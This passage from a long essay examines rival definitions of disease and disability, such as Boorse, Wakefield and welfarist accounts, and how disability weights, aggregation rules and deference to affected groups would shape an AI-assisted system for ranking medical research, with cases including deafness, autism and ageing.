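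They treat illness as one form of disability, and say that research into an illness should be prioritized in proportion to how disabling the illness is. They offer their account as a way to rank medical research, which Boorse never does with his.

Under a definition this broad, everyone is disabled, since everyone has some trait that makes life harder, such as short sight or a tendency to allergies. A drop in IQ from 160 to 140 after heart surgery would be a disability if it made the patient's life go worse, and poor impulse control may be a greater disability than a missing arm. Savulescu and Kahane accept these odd results. They also doubt that achondroplasia reduces quality of life much, apart from the effects of prejudice.

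The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* objects that a definition shouldn't stipulate that disability is harmful, because that assumes the answer to the disputed question. Savulescu and Kahane can reply that they haven't assumed anything about deafness, because whether it is a disability in their sense depends on what makes a life go well and on how deaf people's lives actually go. This reply seems right, but it means their definition can't settle the dispute about deafness either.

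### Five conditions under each definition

Boorse discusses deafness and ageing, and Savulescu and Kahane discuss deafness and the tendency to store fat. Most of the other verdicts in the table come from applying the definitions to cases that are not in the original works.

| | Boorse | Wakefield | Normativism | Welfarist account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay-Sachs disease | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
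| Congenital deafness | Yes | Yes, if it harms the person | Depends on whether hearing or Deaf people judge | Yes for most people today, but trivial for some |
| Autism | Only if some mental function is far below typical | Only if a mental mechanism has failed and this does harm | Depends on who judges | Varies from person to person |
| Obesity | Only if it impairs a function, not if it merely raises a risk | Often no, if the body is storing fat as it evolved to | Yes, where people consider it bad luck | Yes where food is plentiful, no where it is scarce |
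| Ageing | No | Unclear, since organs may not have evolved to last | Probably not, since it happens to everyone | Yes |

All four definitions count Tay-Sachs disease, but no one needed a philosopher to put it on the list.

Boorse and Wakefield agree that a deaf person's ears don't function normally, but disagree about whether that is enough to make deafness a disease. Savulescu and Kahane think deafness is a disability for most people in the world as it is, partly because a deaf person can't hear music or an alarm. In a well-resourced Deaf community, they say, it might be a trivial one. For some deaf adults whose lives are built around being deaf, the ability to hear would count as a kind of disability. So on their account, the same inability to hear would be more disabling in some places than in others, and would become less disabling if a city hired more interpreters.

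Autism is a harder case because people disagree about the facts of function as well as about harm. Boorse left mental health out of his 1977 argument, and he grants that classifying mental dysfunctions requires a theory of what the parts of the mind are for, like the one physiology provides for the body. Without an agreed theory, nobody can say which function falls short in an autistic person. *Defining Mental Disorder*, a collection of philosophers' responses to Wakefield, discusses autism and neurodiversity as a problem for his idea of dysfunction. An autistic person might also compare autism with blood types, which Boorse treats as healthy variation because no single type is the human standard. But under Boorse's rule, a variant is a disease only if it depresses some function far below the average, so assessing the comparison also requires a theory of mental functions.

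Whether obesity is a disease can depend on whether a risk counts as one. Boorse points out that having an appendix exposes people to appendicitis, but the appendix isn't a disease. By the same reasoning, extra fat that only makes diabetes more likely later isn't yet a disease. The American Medical Association's old list of diseases nevertheless included obesity. Modern medicine is often looser than Boorse, and treats high blood pressure as a disease because of the risk it carries.

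Boorse and the welfarists give opposite answers about ageing. A man of 85 with weak muscles is healthy on Boorse's definition if his muscles are typical for his age. Boorse calls this an anomaly that needs more work, because some medical sources list the decline of normal ageing as disease. For Savulescu and Kahane, medicine has a reason to help the man if weak muscles make his life worse, whether or not they are typical.

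More philosophy of this kind probably won't remove the differences. Lemoine describes the usual method as testing a definition against given cases and looking for counterexamples to rival definitions. The method needs cases that people already agree on. A philosopher who used deafness as a test case would first have to decide whether it is a disease.

### How homosexuality came off one list

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders, the DSM. No new discovery about sexual orientation prompted the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, activists argued that psychiatrists were making the diagnosis for offensive moral reasons, and lobbying on moral grounds changed the classification. Naturalists, who think that biology determines what a disease is, argue instead that the activists made psychiatrists see that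 they had broken their own scientific rules by diagnosing a disorder without good evidence of one.

Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who later led a revision of the manual, gave another justification. He argued that even if homosexuality involved a dysfunction, it was not a disorder, because changing social values allowed people to see it as harmless. Wakefield thinks his own definition can account for this, since it requires a disorder to be harmful. But a disease list that depends on social values could add homosexuality again if those values changed back, and in some countries it presumably would.

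Boorse denies that Spitzer or Wakefield can avoid the question of dysfunction. His own answer isn't reassuring either, because it defines functions partly by their contribution to reproduction and so leaves open whether exclusive attraction to one's own sex is a disease. He would say this matters much less than it seems to, because calling something a disease is a theoretical judgement that doesn't imply anyone should treat it. That separation is reasonable in a pathology textbook, but not in a system for ranking research, where any listed condition becomes a candidate for prevention or cure.

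### How "old age" came off another

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose codes appear in death records, insurance claims and large research studies. The tenth edition had a code for "senility". Because that word had become insulting, WHO proposed replacing it in the eleventh edition, ICD-11, with "old age", listed under symptoms and signs not classified elsewhere. A second code would let doctors mark any condition as "ageing-related", which WHO defined as "caused by pathological processes" that progress in later life.

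The International Longevity Alliance, a campaign group, proposed that WHO classify ageing as a disease. It argued that the International Classification of Diseases is essential for registering new drugs, and considered the lack of codes for ageing a major barrier to treatments that would extend healthy life.

Many doctors and organisations of older people objected. *Not a disease* (2021), a call in a Lancet journal for revision, argued that equating old age with disease could do harm in clinics and research. The University of Oxford's *ICD-11 and an argument about "old age"* reports that two specialists in ageing in Brazil feared doctors would write "old age" on death certificates and so distort statistics on causes of death. *Old age and the new ICD-11*, which gives the position of Latin American geriatricians, pointed out that for many old people their age is not a health problem.

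The campaign succeeded. In *How "old age" was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11*, Rabheru, Byles and Kalache (2022) describe meeting the ICD-11 committee in October 2021 and proposing three other terms, including frailty. WHO chose "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". Intrinsic capacity means all the physical and mental capacities a person can draw on. WHO also changed "pathological" to "biological" in the second code. In the January 2026 release, according to Find-A-Code's *MG2A Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity* (2026), "old age" remains only as a deprecated synonym, though "senile" is also still a synonym.

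The two sides disagreed about what the label would do to old people and to drug development, not about whether bodies decline with age, so no measurement could have ended the argument. WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* says that a category's inclusion depends on its usefulness as well as on evidence that the health condition exists, so it was legitimate to argue about usefulness. The result was a decent compromise that removed the insult and let researchers keep a code. The editorial *Aligning gerotherapeutic endpoints with intrinsic capacity* (2026) already links that code to trials of drugs against ageing.

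A condition's name could matter even more to a system that relies on a language model. Every Cure's model, which sometimes misread long names, might give "old age" and "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" different scores, although both refer to the same category. Developers could easily check for this by scoring contested conditions under each of their names.

### Harmless diseases and healthy suffering

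Even if everyone accepted Boorse's definition, the system's list of diseases wouldn't determine which to study first. Many dysfunctions do no harm. Wakefield mentions a tiny red spot on his abdomen, a benign growth of blood vessels, and says that nobody would seriously consider it a disorder. Boorse replies that dermatology books list such spots as skin diseases while also calling them harmless. He even defends the view that a single dead cell is trivial pathology, so that to a pathologist nobody is entirely normal.

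Combining a biological list of diseases with disability weights from the clinic can distort a ranking badly. By Boorse's account, pathologists find some emphysema, a destruction of the air spaces in the lungs, in as much as half the population, and most of these people will never notice it. In an American health survey, only 18 adults in 1,000 said a doctor or other health worker had told them they had it. If we invent a disability weight of 0.2, based on patients who are short of breath, the survey's figure gives 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year for every 1,000 people, while the pathologists' figure gives 500 × 0.2 = 100. Both counts are correct for their own purposes, but the weight doesn't fit the many people in the pathologists' count who have no symptoms.

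Much suffering also involves no dysfunction. Childbirth, for example, hurts because the body is working normally. Boorse notes that being short may reduce a person's quality of life more than a minor allergy does, and that doctors prescribe contraceptives and perform abortions although unwanted pregnancy is not a disease. A system that scored only dysfunctions would give no priority to better pain relief in labour or safer contraception. If it also excluded ageing, research on the body's general decline would qualify only if it were presented as research on a particular disease.

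### What the biology does settle

Boorse says his definition was never supposed to set priorities, which is a good reply to the complaint that it doesn't. In his view, people can add whatever they need to the biological concept to form "disease-plus" concepts, such as harmful disease, treatable disease or disease that insurance should cover. A system for ranking research could use one of these. The biological concept would remain as a "bedrock requirement to block the subversion of medicine by political rhetoric".

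Agreeing on the biology would narrow the disagreement in some cases. A hearing doctor and a Deaf activist can agree on what a variant in the OTOF gene does to the ear. They would still disagree about whether it is a harm and what, if anything, to do about it, and they know that more genetics won't resolve that. A system could record the two judgements separately, with biologists assessing the variant's effect and affected people having a say on harm and what to do. If the system combines both into one score, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects the biological effect or an opinion about deaf people's lives.

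Boorse's definition of disease as biological dysfunction is a weaker foundation than he suggests. It doesn't clearly protect gay people from being classed as diseased, and whether autism is a dysfunction is itself disputed. Requiring dysfunction would also exclude labour pain from the list of research targets. It seems better to use dysfunction to help researchers decide where to look, while allowing other conditions onto the list.

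Adding harm to the definition of disease is also difficult. Kukla (2022) observes that philosophers have struggled to say what kind of badness is essential to disease, given that some diseases have no symptoms. Thorell (2023) points out in *Health and disease between naturalism and normativism* that recent theories often mix biology and values in new ways. But any theory that includes a judgement of harm still requires someone to make that judgement.

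### Hesslow's proposal to drop the concept

Germund Hesslow (1993) argues in *Do we need a concept of disease?* that the distinction between health and disease is irrelevant to most clinical decisions and is a conceptual straitjacket. To decide whether to prescribe a drug, a doctor needs to know what it will do for the patient and whether the patient wants that, not whether the patient's problem is officially a disease.

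Nordenfelt (1993), in *On the relevance and importance of the notion of disease*, argues that decisions about what counts as a disease have important ethical, social and economic consequences. He concedes that the concept's role is not always rational, and takes this as a reason to repair it. The encyclopedia article *Health and Disease* similarly says that if people consider menopause or ageing a disease, research money and scientific attention will follow. The dispute over "old age" supports this. But Nordenfelt is describing how institutions behave now, and the people who build a new system for ranking research don't have to copy them.

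Such a system could score kinds of help instead of diseases. The growth drug, the embryo test and the sleep apnoea treatment for achondroplasia would each be scored separately, according to how much the people concerned want it. A deaf person could ask for better captions without adding to the case for embryo selection. Pain relief in labour would qualify immediately, while treatment for a harmless red spot would get no priority because nobody wants it. This fits the disputed conditions far better than a yes-or-no list of diseases does.

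Researchers would still need disease categories to do the work. People want to breathe easily, but asthma, heart failure and emphysema can all cause breathlessness and need different treatments, so the system would have to connect what people want with the underlying biology. Wants are also hard to compare, because there is no ready-made scale for weighing a thousand people who would quite like better captions against ten who desperately want to stay alive. And people may not ask for help they have never heard of.

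Some people, such as infants, can't say what they want, so someone else has to answer for them. Nearly everyone would give the same answer for an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, but hearing parents and Deaf adults may answer very differently for a baby born deaf.

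## Aggregation: combining everyone's judgements into one ranking

If hearing parents and Deaf adults disagree about what a deaf baby needs, a research-ranking system could count both, as supporters of aggregation propose.

Their strongest argument is that research time and money are limited. A laboratory that spends a year on deafness doesn't spend that year on sickle cell anaemia. Whoever hands out research money therefore ranks diseases, even if they never write the ranking down or would refuse to compare a fatal disease with a disability. If there will be a ranking anyway, a published rule that counts everyone's judgements seems fairer than one that nobody has stated.

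NIH funding shows what an unstated rule can look like. American Action Forum's *Where are the NIH's Funding Priorities?* reviews studies of how the agency divides its budget, about $47 billion in 2024. The burden of each disease in DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding in 1996, 33% in 2006 and 29% in 2019. Past funding predicted 2019 funding better than disease burden did. Probably no official ever proposed giving each disease roughly what it got ten years earlier, and because nobody has announced this policy, patient groups can hardly object to it.

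A weak link between burden and funding doesn't prove that NIH chose badly. Some diseases do great harm but offer researchers no promising leads. One of the studies presents HIV/AIDS as overfunded because it received 10% of the funding while causing 1% of the DALYs, but the burden is low partly because earlier research produced good drugs. A sensible rule would also take into account how much a project is likely to reduce the burden, and at what cost. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025), by an American expert committee, calls an area underfunded only if the burden is high, existing treatments don't deal with it, and current investment is too small to meet the need.

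### Welfare, preferences and moral theories

A rule can add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. QALYs and DALYs are rough attempts at this that use health as a proxy for welfare. A rule can also add up preferences, which means asking people which research they want and counting the answers. The two methods can produce different rankings, since the public might prefer research on childhood cancer to research on back pain even if back pain accounted for more DALYs.

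A rule can instead weigh moral theories by their probability. Suppose the builders of a system are unsure whether deafness makes a life worse. They could take the disability weight that each theory implies and average them:

expected weight = (probability of theory 1 × its weight) + (probability of theory 2 × its weight) + …

In the invented comparison of 100 babies with the fatal infant disease and 1,000 deaf babies, deafness ranks first if its weight is above about 0.1. If the builders think there is a 60% chance that the right weight is 0.2 and a 40% chance that it is 0, the expected weight is 0.12 and deafness ranks first. If they lower the 60% to 45%, the expected weight falls to 0.09 and the infant disease ranks first.

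This method ignores how many people hold a theory, since a theory that few people hold can still be probable. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and no survey can measure the chance that the mere-difference view is correct. The theories also need a common unit, and it is hard to say how many DALYs are lost when people stop seeing children as gifts. A theory with very high stakes can dominate the sum even if it is improbable. If the builders gave a 5% chance to the view that an embryo is a person with 80 years ahead of it, each discarded embryo would count as four lost years.

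Most existing rankings add up welfare or something close to it, so a great deal depends on where the weights come from.

### How survey answers become disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease in every country. In the 1990s a small group of health professionals set its disability weights. For the 2010 round, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) used surveys of the public instead, covering 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 online.

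Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people, each with a different health problem, and said which person was healthier. The household surveys put 15 such pairs to each respondent and kept every description to 35 words or fewer. The researchers then gave each condition a position on a scale of health, so that

share of people who call A healthier than B = Φ(position of A − position of B)

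where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If people split evenly, A and B have the same position. If 84% choose A, the gap is 1, and if 98% do, it is about 2. So the more people agree that one condition is worse, the further apart the model puts the two.

These positions don't show how any condition compares with death. To fix the two ends of the scale, the researchers asked some of the online respondents to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness. If respondents thought, for example, that preventing 5,000 cases of a condition did as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition's weight would be 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2. The comparisons covered 30 conditions, and the researchers used the answers to convert all the positions into weights between 0 and 1.

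For the next round, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The new respondents' answers about the programmes did not seem valid, so the researchers kept the conversion from the earlier online survey. That survey had recruited people partly through scientific journals, meetings and professional contacts, and 93% of its respondents had higher education. A broad public therefore helped rank the conditions by severity, but a much narrower group decided how bad they all are compared with death.

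Salomon and his colleagues deliberately asked who is healthier because they wanted to measure lost health and leave out lost welfare, which depends more on a person's circumstances. Someone who holds the mere-difference view could accept a weight above 0 for deafness, because a deaf person can be less healthy in this sense without having a worse life. But a system that uses the weight to decide what to prevent treats lost health as if it were lost welfare.

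### The current weights, and how much the wording matters

The weights for the three kinds of condition below come from different rounds of the study. *Hearing loss prevalence and years lived with disability, 1990–2019* (Haile, Kamenov and colleagues, 2021) gives the weight for deafness, and *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* (Santomauro, Erskine and colleagues, 2025) gives those for autism.

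| Condition | Disability weight | 95% uncertainty interval | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 | 0.143–0.307 | 2019 |
| Autism without intellectual disability | 0.169 | 0.114–0.236 | 2021 |
| Autism with profound intellectual disability | 0.336 | 0.261–0.418 | 2021 |
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.719 | 0.534–0.858 | 2013 |

The weight for deafness seems to have stayed about the same since. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Global burden of complete hearing loss in people aged 70 and above*, report figures from the 2023 round that work out to about 0.25 per person. That is consistent with a weight of 0.215 for deafness alone, because people who also have ringing in their ears get a higher weight, which was 0.316 in the 2019 round.

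Autism has an average weight of about 0.20 across all levels of intellectual disability, close to that of complete hearing loss. The study by Santomauro and colleagues attributes no deaths to autism, so its estimate of 11.5 million DALYs in 2021 comes entirely from these weights. The general public supplied the judgements behind the weights, although autistic people helped design and write the study. Anyone who thinks autism is not a loss of health would remove most of the 11.5 million.

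The weight for complete hearing loss was 0.033 in the 2010 round. Before the next round, the researchers decided that the descriptions of severe hearing loss had left out its effects on relationships. They added that difficulties in communicating often cause "worry, depression, or loneliness", and the weight rose to 0.215. In the invented comparison, where the infant disease accounts for 7,950 DALYs, deafness would account for 1,000 × 80 × 0.033 = 2,640 DALYs with the old description and 17,200 with the new one. The added words would therefore move deafness from below the infant disease to above it in the ranking.

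The new description also says that the person "cannot communicate verbally or use a telephone". This fairly describes someone who loses their hearing at 70 and knows nobody who signs, but it hardly fits a deaf person who grew up signing, even though the same weight applies to both. Under the social model, society is responsible for much of what the description adds.

Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether the weights hold everywhere. In the 2010 round, each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* found that 82% of the weights from the four European countries fell within the global study's uncertainty intervals. But *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* found that 55 of 226 weights differed from the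 global ones by more than a factor of two.

*Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* gives complete hearing loss a weight of 0.669, three times the global figure. The method of converting answers into weights probably raised the whole scale, because even mild hearing loss, which hardly anyone thinks is terrible, has a weight of 0.138, compared with 0.010 in the global study. If so, the higher weight for complete hearing loss may reflect little of Korean attitudes to deafness, and the choice of statistical method can matter as much as the choice of whom to ask.

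### One set of opinions, two orders

Suppose a system ranks three programmes by asking people to score each one out of 10. All the numbers here are invented. The first programme seeks a cure for the fatal infant disease, and the second seeks a cure for deafness. The third pays for research on support for deaf people, such as better captioning, and on illnesses that often accompany deafness. Deaf people are the affected group in this example, and they score all three programmes.

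| Programme | Public | Affected people |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal infant disease | 9 | 9 |
| Cure for deafness | 7 | 2 |
| Support and accompanying illness | 3 | 8 |

If *w* is the weight on the public's score, each programme gets

total = w × public score + (1 − w) × affected people's score

The cure for deafness gets 7w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 5w, and support gets 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w. The two are equal when w is 0.6, and the cure ranks higher only when w is above that. The infant disease gets 9 whatever w is, so it always comes first.

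Suppose that one person in 500 is deaf. If the system counts everyone equally, w is 0.998, and the cure beats support by 6.99 to 3.01. But deaf people have much more at stake. If the system counted each deaf person's score 500 times, w would be about 0.5, and support would win by 5.5 to 4.5. Support overtakes the cure once a deaf person's score counts for about 333 times as much as a hearing person's.

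That may be reasonable, because most hearing people will notice either programme only as a tiny part of their taxes, whereas a deaf person may use captions every day. It is not obvious who else has a large stake. Hearing parents of deaf children surely do, and many of them might score the cure at 9. Letting people report their own stakes would reward exaggeration. So "count everyone" is too vague to be a rule, because the two obvious ways of doing it rank the disputed programmes in opposite orders.

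### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Its most famous result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce one ranking for the group. Arrow asked for four things:

1. The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people submit.
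2. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
3. The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where they put Z.
4. There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.

He proved that no rule can meet all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails the first. Suppose equal numbers of parents, deaf adults and doctors rank three projects:

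| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Gene therapy | Captioning | Meningitis vaccine |
| Deaf adults | Captioning | Meningitis vaccine | Gene therapy |
| Doctors | Meningitis vaccine | Gene therapy | Captioning |

Two of the three groups prefer gene therapy to captioning, two prefer captioning to the vaccine, and two prefer the vaccine to gene therapy. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no project ranks first.

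The theorem applies only to rules that use the order of people's preferences and ignore their strength. It therefore doesn't show that a fair collective ranking is impossible, though people sometimes read it that way. It doesn't apply to the weighted average in the example of the three programmes, which uses scores, or to DALYs. Nor does it stop a group from agreeing. If everyone puts the fatal infant disease first, the second condition keeps it first in the collective ranking.

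This escape works only if the scores mean the same thing for everyone. If deaf people scored cautiously and wrote 5 for support where hearing people with the same feelings would write 8, the cure would overtake support at a w of 0.43 instead of 0.6. DALYs avoid this problem by stipulating that a year of health counts the same for everyone. The comparison between people is a reasonable moral assumption, but surveys can't confirm it.

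Rules that use only rankings usually violate the third condition, which could matter for a disease list. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Suppose 60 people prefer gene therapy to captioning and 40 prefer captioning, so gene therapy wins by 60 points to 40. Then someone splits captioning into two entries, one for television and one for phone calls, and everybody ranks television just above phone calls. Television captioning now wins, with 140 points to gene therapy's 120.

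| | From the 60 | From the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Captioning for television | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Captioning for phone calls | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Captioning for television now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. A system that applied this rule to a catalogue like Mondo could make the same mistake many times, because Mondo divides some diseases into dozens of subtypes and leaves others whole.

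### Social choice and the training of language models

Developers of language models already use a rule much like the Borda count, often without presenting it as a choice. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developers then fit a score to each answer, so that

share of people who prefer answer A to answer B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is an S-shaped curve much like Φ, and train the model to produce answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It can also inherit the problem with near-duplicates, which is serious for language models because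 they can phrase one answer in many ways.

The method treats people who disagree as if they were measuring the same thing with some error. This is harmless when they are judging whether a summary is accurate, but when they hold different values, combining their answers into a score settles the dispute without anyone noticing. Disability weights have the same weakness because they rely on a formula of the same form. If half the respondents think a deaf person is much healthier than someone with mild multiple sclerosis and the other half think the reverse, the model rates the two conditions as equally healthy, which may be an opinion none of them holds.

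*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. All three questions also arise for research rankings. Social choice theory can't settle whether Every Cure should look beyond three professionals for its Unmet Medical Need Index, but it can show in advance how a proposed rule would affect a small group with strong views.

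Halpern and colleagues add that the scores matter only through how developers use them. Strong training can turn a small gap between two scores into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. Research funders can magnify small gaps too. If support scores 5.5 and the cure 4.5, one funder might divide the money 55 to 45, while another might give everything to support and would need to be much surer of the weights.

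### Whether minorities are outvoted

A common objection is that a small group will lose every time. Under a head count, deaf people would lose the vote on a cure for deafness, and they would lose again whenever the hearing majority disagreed with them about deafness. Weighting each person's judgement by their stake in the outcome is a good reply, provided that people can agree on the stakes.

Supporters of adding up welfare would count how much captioning helps each person who uses it, giving each of them full weight whatever the majority thinks of captioning. This protects deaf people from neighbours who don't care about captions. But if the benefit is measured in DALYs, the majority's opinion still affects the result, because the disability weights come from surveys in which almost nobody was deaf.

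Adding up losses also favours common conditions. A million people who each lose a tenth of a healthy year lose 100,000 years in total, while 1,000 people who each lose 50 years lose 50,000. The National Academies committee notes that such totals can underemphasise rare diseases that devastate the people who have them, and recommends looking at the burden on individuals as well. An aggregation rule could do this by giving extra weight to large individual losses, but its builders would have to specify how much.

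### Whether QALYs undervalue disabled lives

Suppose a heart drug gives two people ten more years of life each. One is otherwise in full health, so the drug produces 10 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The other has a disability that gives each year a quality score of 0.7, so the drug produces 7. A system that ranked research by QALYs gained would therefore give less priority to heart treatments for people with Down syndrome than to equally effective treatments for other people. Many disabled people regard this as discrimination.

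DALYs only partly avoid the problem. They count a death at a given age as the same loss whether or not the person was disabled. But if a deaf woman lives ten years longer, a full calculation would also count ten years of deafness, so the gain would be 10 − (10 × 0.215) = 7.85 years.

Defenders of QALYs can reply that the low score also helps disabled people, because it makes treatments that improve their lives look more valuable. A drug that raised someone's quality score from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years would produce 2 QALYs, but none if everyone's score were already 1. This is true, but disabled people then have to argue that their lives are bad to get research on their symptoms, and that their lives are good to get research that keeps them alive. The low score has no benefit for deaf people who don't want a cure.

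Economists have proposed a better reply, the equal value of life-years gained. This measure counts every added year of life as a full year, whatever the person's disability, and still gives credit for improving the years they would have lived anyway. The heart drug then scores 10 for both people. But the measure can't distinguish a drug that adds ten years of severe pain from one that adds ten comfortable years. A system could report both measures and flag the projects where they differ.

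The objection has changed US law. According to the National Academies, Congress has prohibited using QALYs to decide coverage and reimbursement or to negotiate drug prices. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost threshold that discounts a life because of disability to decide what it covers. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials who negotiate Medicare's drug prices may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending anyone else's. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a rule that bars organisations it funds from using such methods to limit access to care.

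The two bans on Medicare's use of QALYs were in force in 2025. Because they are statutes, they continue to apply in 2026 unless Congress repeals them, whereas HHS could withdraw its own rule more easily. Neither ban covers the choice of research topics, so a research-ranking system may still use QALYs. Its rankings could nevertheless limit what Medicare covers, because a disease that gets no research will never have a treatment to cover.

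### Whether people know enough to judge

People may also score conditions they know nothing about. The weight for deafness jumped from 0.033 to 0.215, which suggests that respondents were judging the description they were given and had no settled view of their own. Among respondents who saw the same pair of conditions twice in one survey, 29% changed their answer.

Better information is the natural remedy, but whoever writes it has to choose what to include, and no 35-word description is neutral between the medical and social models of disability. A third description could say that some deaf people sign, work and raise families among other signers, and it would probably produce a third weight.

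Another remedy is to ask people with the condition, as early critics of DALYs wanted. Later surveys show that their answers often differ from the public's. According to the National Academies committee, the critics objected to experts' assessments because these ignored the lived experience of disabled people. In response, the Global Burden of Disease study replaced the experts with the general public, most of whom have no more experience of a given disability than the experts did.

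Salomon and his colleagues had reasons for not relying on affected people. Someone who is deaf knows a lot about deafness but not about the 200 or so other conditions on the scale. People also adapt, so they might underestimate the health they have lost. The first reason is good, though it applies equally to hearing respondents. The second is weaker for a system based on welfare, because a person who has adapted and now lives well really has lost less.

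People who went deaf as adults have experienced both hearing and deafness, but they are imperfect judges of what deafness is like for a child born deaf. They experienced it as the loss of something they had built their lives around, and the child experiences no such loss. Even perfectly informed respondents could disagree about whether that child is missing something important. An AI system might predict what people would say if they knew more, but that would help only with disagreement that comes from ignorance.

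## Deference: letting a chosen group decide

Every Cure used three professionals as its standard, rather than surveying the public about its 22,701 diseases, and adjusted its prompts until the model's answers roughly matched theirs. Deferring to a chosen group avoids having to weigh a hearing person's opinion of deafness against a deaf person's. But someone has to choose the group, and several have a good claim: the people who have a condition, the individuals and parents who would use a treatment or test, medical experts, and public bodies.

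### People who have the condition

People affected by a condition know what living with it is like, and they bear the results of research into it. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should treat this experience as knowledge. According to the paper, disabled people now mostly supply training data or comment on a finished system, and have little say in how developers interpret the data. For example, developers have tested sign-language AI against hearing interpreters instead of starting from how deaf people sign. Even if people misjudge their own wellbeing, they can say what they want researchers to work on.

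The evidence on autism is unusually good. *What should autism research focus upon?* (Pellicano, Dinsmore and Charman, 2014) surveyed 122 autistic adults, 849 close relatives (nearly all parents or carers), 426 practitioners such as teachers and therapists, and 120 autism researchers, all in the UK. Each person rated 13 research questions from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The table gives the average ratings for five of the questions.

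| Research question | Autistic adults | Relatives | Practitioners | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How public services can best meet autistic people's needs | 4.59 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.30 |
| How to improve life skills | 4.54 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 4.47 |
| How to treat the core symptoms of autism | 3.77 | 4.53 | 4.30 | 4.19 |
| How far genes cause autism | 3.45 | 3.71 | 3.62 | 3.46 |
| How far the environment causes autism | 3.22 | 3.78 | 3.66 | 3.33 |

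Funders had spent their money very differently. Almost £21 million went to autism research in the UK between 2007 and 2011. Of that, 56% paid for work on biology, the brain and cognition, and only 5% for work on services. In interviews, autistic adults described this pattern as "neurotypical priorities regarding us", and one parent complained that research into causes did little for children who were already autistic.

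The researchers mostly agreed with them. When Pellicano and colleagues asked for the three most important questions, 66% of the researchers chose life skills and 51% chose public services. So funding hadn't matched the researchers' stated priorities either. Pellicano and colleagues think that the interests of researchers and funders, and the research capacity in each area, probably determine what gets studied. If so, ranking research by the right people's priorities could still change nothing, because funders would keep paying for the work laboratories were already equipped to do.

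The groups did disagree about the question of treating the core symptoms of autism, which ranked tenth of 13 in the autistic adults' ratings and fifth in the relatives'. If a system pooled all the ratings, the question would rank fifth, because the survey had seven relatives for every autistic adult.

In a newer survey, *What are the autism research priorities of autistic adults in Scotland?* (Cage, Crompton and colleagues, 2024), all 225 participants were autistic adults. They ranked 25 topics that autistic and non-autistic researchers had drawn up together. Mental health came first, followed by diagnosis and by services. Genetics, treatments and causes came last, and 66% of participants put causes among their bottom three. The low ranking of treatments may partly reflect the wording, since the examples included applied behavioural analysis, a form of training that many autistic people oppose.

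Funders have been slow to follow. According to figures cited by Cage and colleagues, services received 9% of NIH's autism research funding between 2008 and 2018, and that share did not grow, while the share for prevention rose from 3.9% to 18%.

### Setting priorities together

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, tries to get patients, carers and clinicians to agree on a single list of questions for research into a condition. The process usually runs as follows:

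1. A steering group with members from all three groups decides what the exercise will cover.
2. A survey asks patients, carers and clinicians what they want research to answer.
3. The organisers merge similar questions and remove those that existing research has already answered.
4. A second survey produces a shortlist.
5. At a workshop, small mixed groups discuss and reorder the shortlist until the participants settle on a top ten.

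The charity Autistica ran such an exercise on autism. According to Cage and colleagues, interventions for mental health problems ranked first, then interventions to develop language skills, then social care for autistic adults. This is compatible with the Scottish result, because someone can want treatment for anxiety without wanting treatment for autism. A list of questions can record that preference, unlike a disease list with one entry for autism.

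Unlike adding up survey answers, discussion can change people's minds. A mother may learn at the workshop why an autistic adult dislikes a therapy, and the adult may learn what it is like to care for a child who hardly sleeps. But a joint list hides any remaining disagreement. Autistica didn't report each group's results separately, so nobody can tell whether autistic people and parents would have produced the same list on their own.

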